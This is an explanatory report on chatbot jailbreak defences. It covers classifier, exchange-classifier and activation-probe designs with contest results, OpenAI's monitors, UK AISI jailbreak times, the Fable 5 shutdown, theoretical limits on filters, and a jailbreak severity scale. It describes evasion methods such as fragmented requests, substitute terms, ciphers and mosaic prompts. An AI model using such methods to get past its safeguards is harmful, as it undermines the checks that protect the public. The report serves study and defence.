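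One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. In later work on classifiers, Anthropic also found infrastructure faults that acted as jailbreaks, so even an accurate classifier can fail to stop a harmful reply if the software that acts on its output is faulty.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers and rules for chemical weapons only. It blocked more than 95% of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, while Claude's own safety training stopped 14%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

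The two headline results therefore describe different systems. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attack refused far too much for public use, and the contestants never attacked the practical version. The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Chemistry questions drew more refusals. When the researchers applied the improved method to the contest's broader set of weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.74%.

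In one direct comparison, the classifiers reduced successful attacks much more than safety training did. The researchers ran a tenth of the contestants' prompts on several versions of the system. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, 14% on the safety-trained model, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 16% figure is low because contestants had often changed a question so much that even the model with no safety training didn't give the harmful answer.

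Sharma and colleagues also argue that imperfect protection adds up over a long project. They suppose that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting one at all twenty steps of a project would then be 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. This assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful for a reusable jailbreak, since whatever gets one answer past the filters will often get the next one past too. The attacker can also retry a failed step. The researchers offer this probability model only as an illustration.

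### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further testing exposed a structural weakness, which was that the input classifier saw only the prompt and the output classifier saw only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that exploited this. One scattered fragments of a request through a long, harmless text. The other got the chatbot to answer in substitute terms that looked innocent without the prompt.

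These disguises also made the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers were still concerned, because the wide gap between the two attacks suggested that attackers could find a disguise that reduced accuracy even less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then checks the reply alongside the prompt as the chatbot writes it. A substitute term is much easier to spot next to the instructions that introduced it, and fragments of a request tend to become recognisable once the chatbot starts to put them together.

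Anthropic ran contests to break both designs, this time with eight questions. Participants found 13 high-risk weaknesses in a rebuilt version of the older design, meaning attacks that got the chatbot to answer more than five of the eight. Four of these got all eight answers, after an average of 27 hours' work. Participants found two high-risk weaknesses in the exchange classifier, one of which got all eight answers and took 100 hours. But the exchange classifier was a larger model reading every reply, and it cost about 50% more to run.

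### A cheap check before a costly one

Few conversations have anything to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing power. The next version first screened conversations with a smaller classifier, which needed about a third of the computing power, and passed on only those it flagged. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

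It passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the pair is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

which is less than half the cost of running the larger one on everything. Newer underlying models and better engineering saved more, and the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

Contest participants found five high-risk weaknesses in this two-stage version but no universal jailbreak. A footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* adds that expert red-teamers working outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The contest result therefore shows only that a few hundred motivated people did not find one within the time limit and for the prizes offered.

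### A probe inside the chatbot

In the sum above, the first stage accounts for 77% of the cost, so it was the obvious place to save more. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses the activations that the chatbot computes anyway as it reads and writes. At each token t, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

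zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here aₜ is the list of activations from all the chatbot's layers, w is the list of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. A score zₜ of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 means about 95%. The researchers calculate that a probe on an open Google model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

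A probe this simple can react sharply to a single token, such as the name of a poison in a crime novel. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the score over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

One alarming word then has little effect, while a passage that stays alarming raises the average. In use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

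The second change deals with the problem that the first output classifiers had faced. The training examples carry one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers instead weighted the penalty at each position by

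ωₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. The positions with the highest scores then count for nearly everything. If an exchange had only three positions, with scores of −4, −2 and 3, their weights would be about 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%.

If that exchange is harmful, the probe is penalized very little for its low scores at the start, because its score was high by the end. If the exchange is harmless, the one high score is penalized heavily. This matches how the system works in practice, where one false alarm is enough to stop a reply. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and the two together worked best.

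On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. This is probably because the probe uses the chatbot's internal processing of the conversation. To get past both, an attacker must find text that the separate classifier labels harmless and that also produces few signs of harm inside the chatbot writing the answer.

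In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the separate classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues measured cost relative to the rebuilt older design, and robustness by the number of high-risk weaknesses that contest participants found.

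| System | Relative cost | Contest queries | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

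Testers found one serious weakness in the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. The tester who found it needed 30 hours, and the weakness did not let them get answers to all eight questions.

Cost clearly fell, but the evidence that robustness improved is weaker than it looks in the table, because the counts are so small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 weaknesses on average. If weaknesses turn up independently, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12% even with no improvement. The evidence for the two-stage system is somewhat stronger. At the older rate, the expected number of weaknesses is 10.6, and the chance of finding five or fewer is about 5%. The newer systems are probably harder to break than the old one, but these contests cannot rank them against each other.

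Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, replaced half the questions, and gave participants practice questions with marking schemes. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers or encouraged them to look for universal jailbreaks, so they probably don't explain the lower rates.

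### What happens to a million exchanges

In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that would mean 55,000 sent to the second stage and 500 blocked. The second stage clears about 99% of the exchanges it receives, and most users never learn that the check happened.

At the 0.38% rate that Sharma and colleagues reported, 3,800 in a million would be blocked. But this comparison overstates the new design's improvement. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, or 730 in a million, so most of the drop came before the exchange classifier or the probe was added. The two figures also come from different rules and different samples of traffic.

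Some of the 500 blocks presumably stop people who are looking for help with a weapon, but such people are so rare that even an extremely accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. If 20 of the million exchanges were harmful and the system caught every one, the other 480 blocks, or 96%, would fall on harmless exchanges.

One block in 2,000 exchanges is a small price for the public as a whole, though a toxicologist may meet one every week.

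### OpenAI's monitors

For GPT-5, OpenAI also put two stages of filtering around the model, but divided the work differently. The first stage is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a second model determines where the reply falls in OpenAI's list of biological threats and whether the user may see it. The system scans users' messages, calls to outside tools and final replies. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack, so it sends less harmless scientific content to the second stage than OpenAI's does. But recognising a subject is easier than recognising an attack, so OpenAI's first stage is perhaps harder to fool.

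OpenAI published recall and precision for each stage. Recall is the share of relevant cases a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Stage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Is this about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Is this dangerous? | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The second stage missed about one dangerous example in six, and about a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI tested it on deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so it should miss fewer in ordinary use. A larger share of its flags might well be wrong there, because so little ordinary traffic is dangerous. The company says it chose to catch as much as possible, even though this meant blocking some safe uses.

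Several groups tested GPT-5's safeguards before release, and their results show how much the model relied on monitors to back up its refusals. Nineteen people with doctorates in biology reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that three contained information practically useful for a biological weapon, and that the monitor would have blocked all three. Participants on Gray Swan's platform submitted 277 successful reports from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI checked 60 examples and found that the monitor would have stopped 58, while the other two were marking errors.

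OpenAI gave UK AISI early versions of the safeguards, the content policy and the monitors' reasoning, none of which an ordinary attacker would see. With this access, the institute found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making it less capable, and one that evaded every layer of the safeguards. OpenAI said it was patching that one, and that anyone who tried to develop such a jailbreak on the public service would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

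People who copy the finished jailbreak skip the failed attempts that trigger the flags. For jailbreaks that become public, OpenAI relies on its bounty and its procedure for quick fixes.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI expects someone building a biological weapon to need help over many steps, so it worries less about a single reply that gets past one layer of safeguards. In September 2026, it wrote that it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to create friction for the general public. It offers vetted researchers separate access with fewer restrictions.

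Hacking is harder to detect this way because many steps of an attack look like ordinary programming or security work, and a user can spread them over several conversations or accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect such abuse in GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, it let the monitors see more context when a user seems high-risk. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

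Even in biology, the balance between helpfulness and safety is still imperfect. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model answered 99% of safe questions properly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best models on the same test refused more than 90% of high-risk questions by combining safeguards in the model with safeguards around it.

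### How long an expert needs

UK AISI measures a safeguard by how long its specialists must work to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one in every system they have tested, and the jailbroken answers are about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

Some systems now take much longer to jailbreak. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. Experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the second, roughly 40 times as long.

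The expert broke the first system by finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new jailbreak. A novice could perhaps have broken the first, since copying takes little skill, but UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to invent a jailbreak like the one used on the second. The added layers seem to have blocked the well-known prompts, at least for this subject.

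Progress has been much slower outside biology. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content, probably because the extra monitors often cover only biology. Resistance also varied widely between companies' systems, and the institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent ones.

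Safeguards against hacking requests may be catching up with those for biology. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had got hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. That is similar to the earlier times for biology, although the systems and requests were different.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. UK AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and found that these scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. This supports the earlier prediction that scale alone would not solve the problem.

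The number of hours experts need to jailbreak a system is more informative than saying that it "can be jailbroken", which is true of every system. But each figure describes one team's success on one system, and luck could easily halve or double it. The figures also measure whether a model complies, and a compliant answer can still be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

### Are jailbroken answers worse?

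Developers have sometimes hoped that jailbreaks that get past strong filters would at least make the chatbot's answers worse. A chatbot that has to read and write in a complicated code has less capacity left for the question. Researchers call the resulting drop in quality the "jailbreak tax".

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much capability models kept under 28 jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 used a cipher. The researchers put multiple-choice questions from five science tests, mostly in biology, inside each jailbreak. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

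Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points).

Much of the difference arose because Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model that cannot decode a question has little chance of answering it. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced performance by less than 10% for every model above Haiku. The performance lost to jailbreaks therefore shrinks as chatbots improve, without any effort from attackers. This complements Wei and colleagues' argument about Base64.

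The jailbreak tax has not disappeared. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on questions that need several steps of reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly test recall. In a preliminary test of a longer task, where the model had to act as well as answer, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training fell 40% under a selection of the jailbreaks.

Small losses can also build up. Suppose a project needs twenty correct answers, and a model that normally gets them all right loses 7.7% of its accuracy on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of twenty correct answers is 0.923²⁰, or about 20%. With a loss of 33.1%, the chance is about 0.03%. The odds are better in real projects, because the model may correct its own mistakes and a user who spots an error can ask again.

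However, the ability a jailbroken model keeps matters more than the share it loses. Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort under an average jailbreak, still beat an unhindered Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. An attacker would do better with the stronger model and a jailbreak that worsens its answers than with the weaker model and no safeguards. The attacker may even avoid most of that loss, because automated search has found jailbreaks that defeat deployed classifiers and leave capability almost intact. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a frontier model's answers much worse when they argue that the model is safe.

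## June 2026: one reported jailbreak takes a model offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. It offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers trained to block dangerous help with hacking. Anthropic had repeatedly said its Mythos models' hacking skills made them too dangerous for general release. The case for selling Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards, because anyone who got past all of them would have something close to Mythos 5.

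By the end of that week, the US government had restricted both models and Anthropic had switched them off worldwide, because of a report of one jailbreak.

### From a test at Amazon to a government order

Anthropic had expected attacks and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers inside and outside the company, including the US government and UK AISI, then attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate misuse.

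It's unclear whether the US government had approved the release. A person close to Anthropic said it had, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected.

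Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 too. Its researchers found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. As Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. This account comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, which would not discuss its conversations with governments. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

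In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. The call and the evaluation could both have contributed. The National Security Agency had reportedly pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Jassy may have given officials a reason to do something they were already considering. But only about a day passed between his call and the order, which left little time to evaluate the jailbreak itself.

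On Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

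### What the government objected to

Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the government had not published the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis. The public therefore knows the government's case only from Lutnick's letter, which reporters obtained, and from what officials said. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics about the danger.

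David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

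It was reasonable to worry, because any reported gap in a model's safeguards deserves urgent attention if a company is selling a model that would be dangerous without them. Officials also had an answer to the objection that every company's models can be jailbroken. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because none reached the level of Mythos. The same kind of jailbreak does matter more on a more capable model.

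A source close to Anthropic disputed the claim that the company had refused to act. The source told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that officials at first gave no details and only asked the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Perhaps both sides described the same call honestly. If a company asks for evidence before withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, an official who thinks the danger is obvious may well see that as a refusal.

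Other motives may have played a part. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon after a dispute over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the order.

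### What the jailbreak had unlocked

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. After reviewing Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, the company published a comparison with other models. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

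Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents and that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The safeguards covered such ordinary work because Anthropic sets them to block any request that does not look clearly safe. It sorts security requests into four categories. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware. "High-risk dual use" includes developing exploits, which professionals do in authorised tests and criminals do in attacks. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, and "benign use" includes debugging. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything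 in the first two categories, but they also block much of the third and occasionally something benign. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the company's view, Amazon's jailbreak unlocked requests within this margin but not the prohibited or high-risk uses.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because a technique that finds easy flaws in one program might find harder ones in another. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, whereas Anthropic said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The public details fit Anthropic's account better, but much of the evidence comes from Anthropic or from someone it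 gave the report to.

### The return and the patch

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. Ten days later the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick attributed the decision to lift the controls to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

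In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick set out the conditions for lifting the controls. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, and he reserved the right to restore the controls. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. Meanwhile, OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had ways to limit the spread of their models.

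Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Because attackers can retry, the patch is strong only if those remaining answers really are of little use. If one attempt in a hundred got past the classifier and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts.

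The figure also applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. A filter that Peng and colleagues patched in 2024 stopped known attacks far better than new variants. Anthropic published no comparable figure for variants of this jailbreak. It said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards held in FAR.AI's tests later in July.

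Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get a good answer.

Someone who tries the blocked technique may still get much the same help from the replacement model, Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's comparison. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the patch closed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but did not make attackers much less capable, and it interrupted programmers more often.

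### Could a company block every jailbreak?

Citing other press accounts, Herrera and Nolan wrote that officials were insisting on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Sacks had described a narrower demand, that Anthropic fix the jailbreak Amazon had found. The government lifted the controls the same day Anthropic publicly called complete protection "probably impossible", so if it ever made the broader demand, it evidently dropped it. But a regulator could still require guardrails that nobody can bypass, which raises the question of whether any company could comply.

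A chatbot could meet the demand by refusing everything, so the interesting question is whether a useful chatbot can meet it. Two papers from 2023 give theoretical reasons to think it can't, one about the model and the other about filters.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a better one. The probability that it produces a text s is

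P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

where P₋ is the bad component, P₊ is the rest, and α is the weight of the bad component. A behaviour score between −1 and 1 measures how good or bad a text is. The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The weight α is greater than zero, so training has made the bad behaviour rare without removing it.
- The bad component stays bad. Whatever text comes before, its average score is at most some negative number γ.
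- The components stay distinguishable. However long the text so far, the KL divergence of P₋ from P₊ over the next sentence is greater than some positive number β.

Under these assumptions (and a technical condition on how much individual sentences vary), for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The length of the prompt, in sentences, is of the order of

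(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε)]

The proof works like updating a belief on new evidence. Take a prompt of n sentences that is typical of the bad component. Once the model has read it, the odds that the continuation comes from the bad component are roughly

[α / (1 − α)] × e^(βn)

so each sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β. Suppose α is one in a million and β is 1. Fourteen sentences make the bad component slightly more likely than not, and nineteen raise its share above 99%. If better training made α a million times smaller again, the attacker would need only about fourteen more sentences. Wolf and colleagues also show that a system prompt telling the model to behave well does not remove the problem. It makes the necessary prompt longer, at most in proportion to its own length.

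This is a real theorem, but a commercial chatbot may not meet its assumptions. The theorem requires the model to contain a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt and never becomes hard to tell from the rest. Nobody has shown that Claude or ChatGPT contains one. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so it could in principle produce any harmful text, but that alone doesn't meet the requirement. The proof also treats the prompt as text the model might have written. A chatbot learns to distinguish a user's words from its own, and a long, menacing message could make it less compliant instead of more.

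Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem proves only that a prompt exists, and finding it could take an impractical amount of work. The prompt might also exceed the product's length limit or set off a filter, neither of which Wolf and colleagues model. Bad behaviour also doesn't imply dangerous ability, since a model that knows nothing about hacking could be thoroughly misaligned and still useless to a hacker. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on safety training alone, but it doesn't settle whether a whole product can be secure.

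### The limits of filters

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined the filters. Their first argument concerns the programs that chatbots write. A filter that judges a program by its effects must work out what the program would do when run. Rice's theorem, a computer science result from the 1950s, implies that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program. The theorem covers every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do.

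A second argument is that filters can miss disguised answers. If a chatbot can follow instructions to transform its answer reversibly, the result can look harmless or meaningless. A filter that does not know the transformation cannot reliably tell what the user will recover from the text.

Finally, a user can ask for pieces that are each permissible and assemble them elsewhere into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests "mosaic prompts". The filter may classify every piece correctly and still fail to prevent the harm.

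The argument from Rice's theorem has the least practical force. The theorem rules out a filter that is always right about every program, but a filter can block every program it can't show to be safe, so that its only mistakes are blocking harmless requests. Anthropic's safety margin works on the same principle. A product with a length limit also has only finitely many possible replies, so a complete list of correct decisions exists in theory, though nobody could compile it. The theorem doesn't determine how often a good filter will be wrong about the requests people actually send.

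The disguise argument is strong against a filter that reads only the reply, but weaker against Anthropic's later exchange classifiers, which also read the prompt.

Mosaic prompts are much harder to dismiss. A developer can look for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations, but an attacker can spread the pieces of a task over several accounts or several companies' chatbots. The attacker needs to know how to divide the task and combine the answers, so the method helps an expert more than a novice.

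The Fable 5 case points to a simpler obstacle. Suppose a program's maintainer and a criminal use exactly the same words to ask a chatbot to find flaws in the program. A filter that checks only those words cannot block the criminal every time without also blocking the maintainer every time. Better training cannot help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two. Anthropic makes a similar point about high-risk security work, where the difference lies in who is doing it and with whose permission. It therefore expects to block this work until it has better ways to restrict access to known users.

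A rule against all jailbreaks would also discourage companies from building in a safety margin. Suppose one company blocks only requests to write malware, while another also blocks a wide range of security questions that are probably harmless. Users will find more ways around the second company's filters because those filters cover more. Most of these jailbreaks will unlock nothing dangerous, but if they all count equally, the more cautious company will look worse and could improve its record by blocking less.

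None of this rules out a useful chatbot that is immune to jailbreaks, but the best evidence that nobody can build one now still comes from testing. UK AISI reported in 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. By the end of June 2026, testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but they had found narrower ones, and Anthropic thought it likely that universal ones would eventually be found. An enforceable standard would therefore have to distinguish between jailbreaks.

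### A scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that use Mythos for defence. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the companies also wanted a standard definition of a universal jailbreak, which the field still lacks.

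The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

| Criterion | A high score | A low or zero score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output at an expert's level, or help that greatly speeds up experts | Nothing beyond what existing tools can do |
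| Breadth | One technique works for many tasks and targets | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try and takes little skill with chatbots | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if one answer is exceptionally dangerous, no quick fix exists, or the jailbreak is worse when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

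Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would score zero for capability gain.

Two invented examples show how the scale distinguishes between jailbreaks. Suppose a narrow jailbreak gets a chatbot to point out a single, well-documented flaw in an old version of a program. It needs dozens of retries, and only the developer and the person who reported it know the technique. Free scanners already find the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating would be the same even if the jailbreak worked every time and thousands of people knew it.

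Suppose a universal jailbreak makes a model give expert-level help with many kinds of attack on many kinds of target. It works on the first try for someone with no special skill, and its inventor has posted it on a public forum. It gets the highest score on all four criteria, so it is rated CJS-4.

Small changes to these examples create difficult cases. If the narrow jailbreak revealed an unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of servers, and no other tool could find it, the capability gain would be high but the breadth would still be zero. Assessors would probably want to use discretion, because a single such answer could do enormous damage. If the inventor of the universal jailbreak told only the developer, the discoverability score could fall from the maximum to zero. The lower score makes sense as a guide to urgency, but it could be too reassuring if somebody else discovers the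 same technique and keeps quiet.

According to Anthropic, weaker models could do the same things as the jailbreak Amazon reported, so the jailbreak's capability gain would be zero or close to it. Anthropic was therefore proposing a scale that would give one of its lowest ratings to the finding that led to its own product going offline. That is a reason to examine the criteria carefully, but not to reject them, because measuring what an attacker gains is sensible and Amazon was also helping to draft the scale.

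Capability gain depends on what attackers can get elsewhere, including from other companies' models. If one company releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models are rated less severe. That comparison is right for a government deciding whether to shut down a single model, because the shutdown would achieve little if attackers could switch to another. It is a worse guide to how much companies should invest in safeguards, since each company could use the others' weak safeguards to justify its own.

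Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. One of these channels is a new programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive, and often pay for, reports of security flaws.

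### An industry proposal and its critics

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system of its own. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's criteria. The Forum's proposal may be accepted more easily than one from a company that had just fought the government over its own jailbreak.

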